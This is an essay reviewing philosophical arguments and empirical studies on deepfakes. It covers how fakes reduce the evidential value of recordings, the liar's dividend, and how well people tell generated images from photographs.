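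The calculation does not assume that the fakes fool anyone. A newspaper that refuses to print stories with a 22 per cent chance of being true avoids many errors, but it also leaves 50 true stories unpublished. Similarly, people who suspend judgement about every video end up with fewer true beliefs as well as fewer false ones. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, list this loss of true beliefs among the harms that Fallis fears.

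### Signals that survive cheats

In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga accept that fakes reduce the information pictures carry, but deny that this makes fakes a serious threat. They point out that animals constantly send deceptive signals, yet animal signalling survives. Biologists attribute this to several safeguards, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga find a counterpart to each in photography.

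| Safeguard | In animals | In photography |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver want the same thing | Hungry nestlings beg, and their parents want to feed them | People who share family albums or news pictures want them to be accurate |
| The sender's build makes faking hard | A funnel-web spider's weight determines how it shakes the web, and it retreats from a rival at least 10% heavier | A Polaroid leaves no negative to combine with others, and automatic cameras limit interference |
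| Faking costs more than honesty | A weak peacock can't afford a showy tail | A child can take a snapshot, but a convincing composite takes skill and time |
| Others punish cheats | Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and gives no call | Newspapers and journals act against people who manipulate pictures |

Each safeguard has gaps, but Atencia-Linares and Artiga think that together they keep fakes in the minority.

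The effort needed to make a convincing fake is the safeguard that has weakened most. In 2022 a convincing deepfake still took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of time, and plenty of high-quality recordings of two people who looked alike. Now a person can get a still picture by typing a sentence, and Microsoft's Lens makes one in about three seconds. Photographing a burning oil terminal still requires someone to get to one while it is on fire, so a fake of such a scene is now much easier to make than a real photograph. Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that photographs might lose their value as signals if technology made honest and dishonest ones equally easy to produce, but they saw no sign of this at the time. Cameras still limit interference, but this helps only a viewer who already knows that a camera made the picture.

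People who share pictures and people who view them have the least common interest in accuracy where viewers most need pictures. Parents who share photographs of a new baby want them to be accurate, but telling people about the baby would work almost as well. Atencia-Linares and Artiga count eBay as a case of common interest, but a seller there may prefer to hide the flaws that a buyer is looking for. Punishment can still deter fakers, but only those who can be identified and have something to lose.

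Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that trusting pictures can be reasonable even if most are fake, provided that being fooled does little harm. A flower's colour and shape signal pollen to insects, but some flowers with these signals have none. An insect loses very little by visiting one, so visiting every flower can be worthwhile even where most have no pollen. If the fakes were carnivorous, a few would be enough to make visiting a mistake. Similarly, if most deepfakes showed cats in funny situations, people would do better to keep trusting video and accept some false beliefs about cats.

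With the newspaper's numbers, whether to believe a clip depends heavily on the stakes. When 1 per cent of false rumours come with footage, believing a clip is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a mistake is less than about five and a half times the benefit of a correct belief. When 20 per cent do, the harm must be less than about 28 per cent of the benefit. Cat videos would probably meet the stricter condition, but accusations of bribery would not, since a false one can ruin a politician and bring a libel suit.

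This is a good argument for continuing to use pictures, but it concedes that people may learn less from them. Atencia-Linares and Artiga say that a signal can be reliable in a broad sense if trusting it is more beneficial than ignoring it, even if it is usually false. A person who believes every cat video may be no worse off in practice, but still has many false beliefs about cats.

They also argue that mimics depend on the animals they imitate. If harmless banded snakes became too common, predators would stop avoiding the bands and the imitation would stop working. By the same reasoning, fakes should not become common enough to crowd out honest pictures, because viewers would then ignore both. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor finds a related hope in several papers. Marco Viola and Cristina Voto, for instance, expect pornographic deepfakes to become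 less hurtful as people grow more sceptical of anything that looks like a photograph. That would help the victims, but viewers who guard against fakes by doubting everything photographic also lose what genuine pictures could teach them, which is what Fallis feared.

### True, but only by luck

Fallis also remarked that a person who forms a true belief by watching a genuine video may still not know that it is true. Taylor Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, develops the point with a well-known example. Henry is driving through countryside full of barn façades, which look like barns from the road but have nothing behind them. He points at what happens to be the only real barn in the area and says that it is a barn. He is right, but most philosophers deny that he knows it. One explanation is that his belief is not safe, meaning that he could easily have formed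 a false belief in the same way.

Matthews argues that deepfakes can put viewers in Henry's position. In one example, a radiologist called Derek happens to pick the only genuine lung scan in a batch, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the others. He correctly concludes that the scan shows no tumour. According to Matthews, Derek does not know this, because he could easily have picked another scan and been wrong.

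In a 2019 experiment, researchers added fake tumours to scans and showed them to three radiologists, who missed the fakes about 90 per cent of the time. Even after the researchers warned them, the radiologists misdiagnosed about 60 per cent of the scans with fake tumours.

But Derek is a poor example for the argument, because the hacker only adds tumours. A fake could easily have made Derek believe in a tumour that was not there, but it could not have made a diseased lung look clear. His belief that this patient's scan is clear therefore seems about as safe as it was before the attack. Matthews can reply that Derek's method, reading whatever scan comes up, could easily have given him a false belief about another patient, which is enough on the version of safety Matthews discusses. The case would be stronger if Derek had found a real tumour in the genuine scan, because a fake could easily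 have produced the same belief.

Matthews then changes the case so that the batch contains only one fake. His main target is Duncan Pritchard's theory of knowledge, which judges how easily something could have happened by how little would have had to be different, not by how probable it was. A losing lottery ticket was very unlikely to win, but it would have won if a few numbers had come up differently. Derek could likewise have picked up the fake scan with hardly anything else being different, so on Pritchard's theory he still lacks knowledge. Matthews argues that online video is already like this batch, with a few excellent fakes among many genuine clips, and that Pritchard's theory therefore implies that people gain very little knowledge from it.

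Matthews treats this as a difficulty for the theory and turns to John Greco for an alternative. Greco requires only that a person's way of forming beliefs almost always gives true ones in the circumstances. A radiologist meets that standard if a large batch contains one fake, but not if it is full of them. This standard fits better with how people treat other sources, since a reader can learn the date of a battle from an encyclopaedia that contains a few mistakes. The judgement about Henry can also be disputed. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) notes that in several studies non-specialists were more willing than philosophers to say that people in his position have knowledge.

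### Which fakes threaten which beliefs

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that fakes undermine only the beliefs to which they are relevant, just as someone in a countryside full of fake barns can still know that there is a cow in the road. The vast majority of deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and he doubts that they greatly reduced what viewers could learn from a film of a politician's speech. He admits that he cannot say exactly what makes a fake relevant. A deepfake of one senator using a slur might cast doubt on other videos of that senator, on videos of any senator, or on videos of anyone using a slur.

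Harris thinks fakes can do damage even if nobody makes them. Suppose a genuine video of a politician using a slur appears just before an election. The politician's opponents had been about to make a deepfake of the same thing, but dropped the plan when the real video appeared. Viewers of the real video have a true belief, but they could easily have got it from a fake. The mere possibility of making a fake is not enough to undermine knowledge, however, because people can always lie and others still learn from what they say. In a society of saints with perfect deepfake software, nobody would need to doubt a video. Harris concludes that the threat depends on how likely convincing, relevant fakes are to turn up in a particular environment, which depends on who is able and motivated to put them there or remove them.

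On this view, a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than a video of the same politician offering a platitude. The two are equally easy to fake, but hardly anyone would bother faking the platitude. In Fallis's terms, the two kinds of video have different false positive rates. A viewer who applied one average rate to all video would trust the slur video too much and the platitude video too little.

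Harris has found a real limit on the damage, since he expects pictures of ordinary life to stay mostly genuine. But people have most reason to fake crimes, atrocities and scandals, which are also the events for which others most need pictures as evidence. His expectation also depends on faking taking some effort. Few diners would once have spent an evening in Photoshop adding a hair to a photograph of their soup to get a refund, but this now takes one typed request.

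Harris also replies that viewers can consider where a picture came from. In his essay on why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict, he borrows an example from the philosopher Barry Stroud, in which a man is locked in a room full of televisions and cannot check any of them against the world outside. Comparing the screens would not help him much. People outside the room are better off, Harris says, because they can judge sources. A clip from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while the same clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence however realistic it looks. He adds that sources mattered long before deepfakes, since people could already mislead others with lookalikes, altered playback speeds and false captions.

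This does not conflict with Fallis's measure, which can take the source into account. If footage accompanies 1 per cent of false rumours on a careful broadcaster's channel and 20 per cent on anonymous accounts, the same clip could carry 3.1 bits of information on the broadcaster's channel and 1.1 on an anonymous account. Harris is also right that video could always be manipulated. But Fallis's claim is about how much information video carries, and that can fall a long way even if it was never at the maximum.

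Relying on sources passes part of the problem to broadcasters, as Harris himself accepts in an earlier paper that Cavedon-Taylor summarises. A broadcaster can vouch for what its own crews film, but much important footage comes from strangers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga mention the phone pictures that amateurs took of the 2009 Iranian election, the 2011 tsunami in Japan and the Arab Spring. Few people had reason to trust those photographers personally, but they did not need to, because the pictures were hard to fake. Such pictures lose the most value as evidence when viewers have to ask who is vouching for them.

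Cavedon-Taylor quotes the philosopher Richard Moran, who wrote in 2005 that a photograph keeps all its value as a document even if the photographer turns out not to be presenting it as a true record, because that value depends on the camera. This was reasonable when viewers could assume that a camera had made the picture. Today, if someone who posts a picture refuses to say that it is a true record, viewers have less reason to think it came from a camera.

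### How cheap and how common

These arguments depend on facts in different ways. Fallis's formula holds whatever the facts are, but the size of the loss depends on how often convincing fakes appear for events that did not happen. Atencia-Linares and Artiga's argument works only if faking is costly or most fakes are harmless. On Pritchard's theory, a fake threatens knowledge if it could easily have taken the genuine picture's place, so fakes that are easy to make may be enough even if they are rare. On Greco's theory, fakes must be common in the viewer's circumstances. Harris's reassurance holds only if most people have little motive to fake most things and trusted sources make few mistakes.

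Still pictures have become easier to fake since 2022, which weakens the optimists' case. Typing a request is now enough, and once someone has downloaded a generator, no company can refuse their requests to it. Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote in 2022 that most viewers quickly spotted the deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to surrender, but that is evidence about only one early fake.

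The figures on how common fakes are help much less. OpenAI's 2026 figure of more than 3 billion pictures a week counts everything its image tools make, including cartoons, posters and pictures that nobody shares. If one in a million were a convincing false picture of a public event, there would be about 3,000 such pictures a week. If one in a hundred million were, there would be about 30, and the total is compatible with either. Harris writes that most visual misinformation still consists of cheap fakes, such as real footage with a false caption, but he gives no figure.

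How far to trust a particular picture depends on the event it claims to show, as well as on how many fakes are in circulation. After a real earthquake, survivors take thousands of photographs, and a handful of fakes among them may make little difference. If the earthquake never happened, every picture of it is false, however rare fakes are elsewhere. In 2023, a generated picture showed an explosion at the Pentagon that never happened, so there were no genuine photographs of it.

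## What happens when recordings can no longer settle a dispute?

Fallis's calculation covers what people learn from watching a recording. Recordings also affect what people say when there is no recording to watch, because a speaker who might be on tape has a reason to be careful. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that this influence matters a great deal, and that convincing fakes could destroy it even if they fool hardly anyone.

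### The backstop

People can check only a small part of what they believe, so they mostly take one another's word. Rini thinks this is reasonable because listeners expect speakers to be sincere and to know what they are talking about, and a speaker who repeatedly falls short gets a reputation as "a liar or an idiot". Fear of that reputation makes even people with little good will careful about what they say.

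Recordings add to the fear. Sometimes they correct a false statement after the fact, which Rini calls acute correction. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, and his aides repeated the denial to the public. In 1974 he had to hand over a June 1972 tape from his own secret recording system, on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

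Most of the time nobody plays a recording, but the chance that one exists still discourages people from lying. Rini calls this passive regulation and considers it the more important effect. In May 2017 President Donald Trump fired the FBI's director, James Comey, who alleged that this was retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope that there are no 'tapes'" of their conversations, and a month later admitted that he had none. By Rini's account the tweet helped Comey's credibility, because a head of the FBI would have remembered Nixon's tapes and chosen his words knowing that a recording might turn up.

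Recordings can only regulate speech in this way if they carry more weight than a witness's word. Rini explains the extra weight with the view that photographs give perceptual knowledge, which she extends to sound and video. She then imagines a "backstop crisis", in which someone produces a recording to settle a dispute and the accused plausibly replies that it is fake. Nixon could not plausibly have said this in 1974. But Rini, who is no admirer of Trump, writes that if a tape of him colluding with Russian agents had surfaced in 2020, she would have seriously doubted it because so many people had a motive to fake one.

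Once good fakes exist, people can reasonably doubt even a genuine tape. Rini argues that after a few disputes over whether a tape is real, people would treat any recording as testimony, worth only as much as the reputation of whoever supplied it. Recordings could then no longer serve as an independent check on witnesses. Speakers would also lose a reason to be careful, since anyone caught on tape could claim it was a deepfake and might even be right. Rini fears general disbelief more than successful deception. Such disbelief requires only that people know good fakes exist, even if no one ever believes one.

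Sorell (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* that Rini exaggerates how much recordings regulate speech. Suppose Adam leaves a casual acquaintance a voicemail claiming to be at the office when he is drinking in a bar. Being recorded gives him little reason to be honest. If a security camera then films him getting into his car drunk and the police stop him, he has a strong reason to tell the truth, though Sorell attributes this mainly to the powers of the police. Sorell concludes that recordings back up disputed testimony and have little effect on the rest. This seems right, and Rini partly allows for it by limiting her claim to public events. The backstop that recordings provide is smaller than she suggests, but it still covers criminal trials, harassment complaints and presidents' denials, where people most need one.

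Sorell also doubts that a crisis like Nixon's could happen again. In 1974 most Americans followed the same few news sources, which largely agreed on the facts. The audience is now so divided that a single tape could hardly unsettle everyone at once. He points out that millions of people explained away the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which they could watch live on television, and asks what further harm deepfakes could do to such viewers. They might do little, but recordings of that day also helped to support criminal charges. If recordings could no longer be trusted, courts would lose evidence that can persuade them even when it fails to persuade partisans.

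### Why photo editing did not do the same

People have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, yet they still take one another's word about most things. Rini gives four answers to this objection, some better than others.

She suggests that film and sound grip people more than still pictures do, so losing faith in them would be more of a shock. That does not explain why a crisis would happen, though it may explain why one would hurt.

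She also points out that a faker could now quickly produce footage when challenged. In 2016 a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing because nobody thought anyone could fake two matching clips on demand. Once people think this is possible, a second clip does much less to settle a dispute.

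She also argues that someone who wants to disrupt public debate can flood it with conflicting fakes of the same event, without caring which ones people believe. When there are enough fakes, she says, people stop trying to judge what is real and believe whatever suits them.

The best explanation for why photo editing did little visible damage is that people could turn to video when a photograph looked doubtful. In 2019 a photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a campaign rally, and a journalist who suspected it was doctored looked for the video, which showed something only slightly less strange. Rini concludes that still photographs may already have become no better as evidence than testimony, without anyone noticing. If so, convincing fake video weakens photographs as evidence as well as video.

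### Trust in a practice

Habgood-Coote thinks the argument goes wrong by sorting knowledge into two kinds, what people learn through their own faculties and what they learn by relying on someone else. If those were the only kinds, a recording that stopped being like perception would have to become like testimony. He argues that recordings were never purely one or the other.

He builds on Lopes's point that the press punishes manipulation and on Goldberg's account of thermometers. Goldberg was at first inclined to think that a reading involves only a person and an object, since nobody has lied if it is wrong and it makes no sense to blame the thermometer. Goldberg later gave more weight to the people behind the instrument. A user relies on all of them without relying on any particular one, which Goldberg calls diffuse epistemic dependence. Someone who reasons "if that were true, I would have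 heard about it by now" depends on others in the same way, trusting newspapers, gossip and public announcements in general to have carried the news.

On Goldberg's account, a reading justifies belief if the people responsible for the instrument follow suitable norms. If they do not, the belief is unjustified even when the reading happens to be right. Users may also hold makers they have never met to those norms.

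Habgood-Coote applies this to the practice of making and sharing recordings. Anyone who passes off a deepfake as real breaks its norms, but people were already breaking them with misleading cuts and old footage under new captions. Deepfakes therefore lower the quality of what viewers can learn but don't turn it into a different kind of knowledge. He also argues that if passing off deepfakes as real were serious enough to make the whole practice worthless, the same standard would have ruled out learning from photographs all along, because faking has been so common since the 1840s.

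In a footnote he questions whether recordings were ever the foundation of everything else. Perhaps people check sources of testimony against one another, and each source helps to correct the others. If recordings became mere testimony, people could check them in the same way, and the practice would continue.

How well people could settle disputes by comparing testimony depends on whether the sources are independent. Nixon's aides agreed with one another, but their accounts all came from Nixon, so comparing them would only have made his denial look better supported. The tape was valuable because its content did not depend on what he wanted people to think.

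Disputes about public events are easier to settle because there are many witnesses, but the crowd at John F. Kennedy's assassination in 1963 disagreed about where the shots came from. Investigators used Abraham Zapruder's film to settle on one account. Rini mentions a theory that the film also misled them, because they assumed it covered all three shots when the first came before Zapruder started filming. This example supports Habgood-Coote more than Rini, since it suggests that witnesses and recordings equally need checking against each other.

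When a dispute concerns something that happened in private, there may be no other witnesses. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, but she had recorded him on her phone. Fukuda admitted that the voice perhaps sounded like his, but said he could not tell because he could "only hear my voice through my own body". The public did not accept this, and he soon had to resign. Without the recording, it would have been her word against that of a powerful man. Rini notes that members of marginalised groups have often lost such disputes, and that phone videos of police brutality against Black Americans have helped them confront a disbelieving public. If recordings could no longer settle disputes, people might well still be able to check one source of testimony against another, but those whose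 word others discount would lose the most.

### Once fakes are easy to make

In 2023 Habgood-Coote also argued that convincing deepfakes were hard to make. He called most of them "superbly janky" and cited the crude videos of Zelensky and Putin that appeared during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

This premise no longer holds for still pictures, which people can now make by typing one sentence. It was already doubtful for sound. In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Cavedon-Taylor (2025) reports that in 2019 criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone so well that an employee who knew him sent them $243,000. By 2025 Cavedon-Taylor considered competently made fakes of all kinds, including video, almost impossible to tell from genuine recordings, but still thought that making them took specialist knowledge.

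The claim about kinds of knowledge holds however easy it becomes to make a bad thermometer, because thermometers would still be instruments and readers would still depend on the people behind them. But the hope that the loss of quality will be modest depends on how easy bad ones are to make. Suppose anyone could make, for free, an exact lookalike of a thermometer that displayed any number they chose. If manufacturers followed their norms as strictly as before, a hospital that bought directly from them would be unaffected, but someone who found a thermometer in the street could learn nothing from it.

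Norms bind the members of a practice, so they help a viewer only if the viewer can tell that a recording came from one of those members. When faking was hard, a recording's appearance was fairly good evidence that it did. Easy faking also weakens the argument from history. Photography survived fakes as laborious as Appert's, but that is poor evidence that it can survive any number of fakes that take almost no work.

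Habgood-Coote is probably right about the kind of knowledge recordings provide, but too relaxed about how much of it is at risk. The kind also matters less than the debate over it suggests. If recordings became so unreliable that a court or newspaper could no longer use one to settle a dispute between two people, the crisis Rini describes would have happened, however philosophers classified recordings.

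His preferred remedies are social. He would like "deepfake" to become a term of disgrace, as "faker" did among press photographers. He also mentions the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. Such policing can still work within a community that cares about it. He also suggested taking down freely available tools, but this can no longer do much about generators people already have on their computers.

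### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They point out that this benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who have been warned about fakes are more likely to doubt real recordings too. Campaigns that teach people to be suspicious of video therefore also make it easier for people to deny genuine footage of themselves.

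Public figures were dismissing pictures and recordings as fake before good fakes were common. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said that some of the pictures of police violence in Catalonia were fake. The same year an American mayor, Jim Fouts, described recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. People other than the person recorded can also make false accusations of fakery, and they may believe what they say. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after months out of public view following a stroke. Some of his opponents claimed the video was machine-generated. The accusation contributed to a failed coup, and the video now seems to have been real.

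*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the dividend in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, while others read a transcript of it. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, invented by the researchers, claiming that the story was false and misleading. One version stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents and asked supporters to rally round.

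Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much their combined answers differed from those of participants who saw no response, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| The politician's claim | Transcript, 2021 | Transcript, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
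| Opponents are behind the story | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant gain | +0.14 |

Schiff and colleagues describe 0.2 as a medium effect by the standards of political psychology. In the 2021 experiment, 44 per cent of those who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false denial. Falsely calling the evidence fake also won more support than apologising or staying silent, and worked at least as well as an ordinary denial, though fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

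The difference between the columns roughly measures how much a recording limited the benefit of lying at the time. The politician benefited from lying when participants read a transcript and had only someone's word for what was said, but mostly did not when they saw the politician say it. If Rini is right, this difference should shrink as people get used to the idea that video can be faked. The 0.14 in the last column fits that prediction, but it is weak evidence because the two experiments recruited people through different survey companies. The claim that nobody can be sure what is true, which is closest to what Rini fears, did not help the politician against video in either year. Convincing fake video was also harder to make when both experiments were run, so the results may overstate how well video resists a denial now.

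The experiments may also exaggerate the dividend because the researchers cropped news banners out of the clips, so that views about a broadcaster would not affect the answers. On Habgood-Coote's account, this removed the clue viewers most need, since their trust depends on who vouches for the footage. A politician might gain less from denying a story that came from a named and respected source.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend comes from changes in what people believe. The false denials raised support, but they did not consistently lower belief in the scandal and generally left trust in the media unchanged. Some participants may have believed the story and welcomed an excuse to overlook it.

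### A reason against honest politics?

Cavedon-Taylor has a stranger worry. He thinks that deepfakes count against making politics more truthful, because truthful politics would make them more dangerous.

Deepfakes have done little damage to elections so far. During the race for the 2024 Republican nomination, an advertisement for Ron DeSantis used fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans disliked. The pictures had little effect, and DeSantis dropped out half a year later. An analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries in 2023 found that they had little effect on the results. Over the same years, deepfakes did immediate and serious harm to women whose faces people put into pornography.

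Cavedon-Taylor thinks political fakers have little to gain because voters expect so much spin and lying that they are skeptical of all political information. He doesn't think the obstacle is the quality of the fakes, since a fake only has to convince someone glancing at a phone. If reforms such as tougher fact-checking and penalties for lying succeeded, voters would become more trusting and fakers would have more to gain. The catch-22 in his subtitle is that either politics stays dishonest or voters become easier to deceive with fakes. He presents deepfakes as only one reason against reform, which other reasons may outweigh, and concedes that it looks speculative to assume that honest politicians would make voters more trusting.

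The evidence from elections does not count against Rini's prediction that recordings would gradually lose their authority, because an election can go ahead normally while that happens.

Some invented numbers help to test the catch-22. Suppose that a voter now meets 60 true political claims a month, 40 false ones and one deepfake, and believes half of them. That gives the voter 30 true beliefs and about 20 false ones. After reform, the voter meets 90 true claims and 10 false ones and believes 80 per cent, which gives 72 true beliefs. To end up with more false beliefs than before, the voter would have to meet at least 16 deepfakes a month. That could happen, and a single deepfake of a crime on the eve of an election could also do more harm than a month of ordinary spin. But Cavedon-Taylor's argument depends on a large increase in deepfakes, or on very harmful ones, and he does not show that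 reform would bring about either.

He also assumes that trust would spread from politicians to anything that seems to show them. It might instead stay with the sources that earned it. Learning that a fact-checked broadcaster is reliable would give voters no reason to believe a clip from an anonymous account. Cavedon-Taylor is right that even a scrupulously honest politician could not expect everyone to take their word that a damaging video was fake, and that people should look into it. But better fact-checking would make the video easier to investigate, and penalties for lying would make a false denial riskier, which should reduce the liar's dividend.

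Reformers who want to penalize politicians for lying also need a way to show that recordings are genuine. To punish a politician for lying, someone has to prove what the politician said or did, and recordings have often provided the proof, as they did against Nixon. A politician who can plausibly call the recording a fake has little to fear from the penalty.

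## Can people tell generated images from photographs, and do they now doubt real ones?

A politician gains from calling a genuine photograph fake only if the audience can't tell that it is real. Researchers usually test people's ability to tell by mixing photographs with generated images and asking participants to sort them. If half the pictures are generated, someone who guesses will be right about half the time.

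US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71 per cent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time. Das reports these figures in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

### What gave the older images away

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at Northwestern University with generators from 2024. They collected 149 real photographs from the internet and used Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion to make more than 3,000 images of similar scenes, keeping 450 that did not look generated at first glance. On a website, 50,444 participants made almost 750,000 judgements. The researchers randomly varied how long each picture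 stayed on the screen, from one second to unlimited time.

Participants correctly identified 76 per cent of the generated images and 74 per cent of the real photographs, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* Some identified only 32 per cent of the generated images and others identified all of them, but part of the difference must be luck, since some people judged only one picture.

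Pictures of groups were easier to judge than portraits. A generator has few chances to make mistakes in a close-up of one face against a blurred background, while a candid picture of several people contains many hands, a lot of hair and several shadows that must be consistent. Kamali and colleagues sorted the mistakes into five kinds: impossible anatomy, shiny or plastic-looking textures, objects that could not work, violations of physics such as misplaced shadows, and scenes that would be unlikely in the society they show. The kind of mistake and the time people had to look both affected how often they caught it.

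Generated images were also harder to spot when a person had selected them. Outside the laboratory, a faker can likewise make twenty pictures and post the best one.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of Microsoft's online "Real or Not Quiz" and found that 62 per cent were correct. According to TechSpot, each player saw 15 pictures drawn at random from stock photo libraries and various AI models. The most convincing fakes included faces in profile from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, so images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. The researchers attribute the look of a generated image to the pictures its model was trained on, so viewers may be recognising the polish that comes from training on attractive photographs, even when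 the image contains no mistakes.

These experiments differ in which subjects people found hardest. Microsoft's players did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people classified images, sound and video in surveys designed to resemble a news feed. They did worst on human faces (46.6 per cent) and best on landscapes (54.7 per cent). Each result depends on which fakes the researchers used, so neither supports a general rule about which subjects to trust.

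### Why results from before 2025 no longer apply

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested participants on the kind of photographs people send to shops, insurers and courts. They collected 200 genuine ones in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food and receipts, and left out any that looked professionally staged. GPT-4o described each photograph, including flaws such as bad lighting or poor framing, and the team used the first picture that each of six image generators made from each description. The 136 participants, who did not need forensic training to take part, each judged ten genuine pictures and ten generated ones.

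They were right 64.8 per cent of the time when they gave a definite answer. That average conceals large differences between the generators.

| Generator | Share of its images that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% |
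| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 48.5% |

All six generators worked from the same descriptions, so most of the difference must come from the generators. If Tan and colleagues had used only the two whose images people spotted most often, they could have reported that people are good at spotting fakes. Similarly, an accuracy figure from 2023 or 2024 applies to the generators of those years.

Older results are also out of date because the mistakes that helped viewers have become rarer. An expert told CBS News for *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and similar signs have largely disappeared. Participants in the Northwestern experiment caught about three quarters of the images, which researchers had picked for realism. Tan's participants caught only about half of the images from the three strongest generators, though those had not been picked for realism.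 The difference is large, but the comparison is rough because one set showed people and the other mostly objects. OpenAI has since followed GPT-Image-1.5 with ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, so Tan's figures probably overstate how well people do now.

People can still recognise a generated image by what it shows. Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, and her co-authors analysed more than 28,000 generated images on Instagram. Even the most photorealistic differed from reality in their physical details, their settings or what the figures were doing, as Russell (2026) reports in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* Russell's examples of viral generated images include "Shrimp Jesus", a haloed figure with the body of a crustacean. But a generated picture of a cracked phone screen, sent to a shop to get a refund, doesn't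 need to show anything strange.

### Telling pictures apart and saying "fake"

People's accuracy at spotting generated images depends partly on how well they can tell them from photographs and partly on how readily they say "fake". Someone who calls every picture fake will catch every generated image without being able to tell the two apart. To measure that ability, researchers also need to know how often people call real photographs fake.

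In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, participants were right about 49.4 per cent of images. Across all the media in the study, they were right about 64.6 per cent of the genuine items and 38.8 per cent of those with synthetic content. They did better on genuine items because they usually answered "real" to both kinds. They called 35.4 per cent of the genuine items fake, almost the same share as for the synthetic ones.

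By the same comparison, Tan's participants were slightly better at distinguishing Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures from real photographs than the researchers suggest. They called 48.5 per cent of the generated pictures fake, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than chance because it is close to half. But they called only 35.8 per cent of the real photographs fake.

A survey by the marketing consultant Joe Youngblood, *Study: American Consumers Are Not Fooled by AI Generated Images*, seems to contradict the pessimistic results. In it, 4,016 Americans looked at pairs of pictures and chose the generated one. They were right 71.63 per cent of the time, according to DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren't Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows*. The generators dated from before OpenAI's 2025 image update, which explains part of the difference. The task was also easier, because respondents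 knew that exactly one picture in each pair was generated and only had to decide which looked more suspicious. This meant that a general readiness to say "fake" could not affect their answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for such tasks, gives a way to compare the two designs. Suppose that every picture gives viewers some impression of fakeness, that these impressions follow a bell curve for each kind of picture, and that the averages of the two curves are *d* standard deviations apart. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, a viewer with no leaning towards either answer will be right this often:

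$$\text{pairs: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{single pictures: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

A score of 71.63 per cent on pairs implies that *d* is about 0.81. A viewer with that ability would be right about 66 per cent of the time on single pictures, close to the 62 per cent in Microsoft's quiz. Youngblood's respondents were therefore probably not much better than other people at spotting fakes. Someone scrolling through a news feed rarely sees a fake next to the real photograph it imitates.

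### What a verdict of "fake" is worth

Most quizzes contain about as many generated images as real ones. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of the pictures a person sees are generated. The viewer flags 54 per cent of those as fake, which is Epoch AI's figure for recent models, and, as an assumption, also flags 46 per cent of the real ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, 100 are generated and 900 are real. The viewer flags 54 of the generated ones and 414 of the real ones, so a flagged picture is generated only about 11.5 per cent of the time:

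$$P(\text{generated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.54 \times 0.1}{0.54 \times 0.1 + 0.46 \times 0.9} \approx 0.115$$

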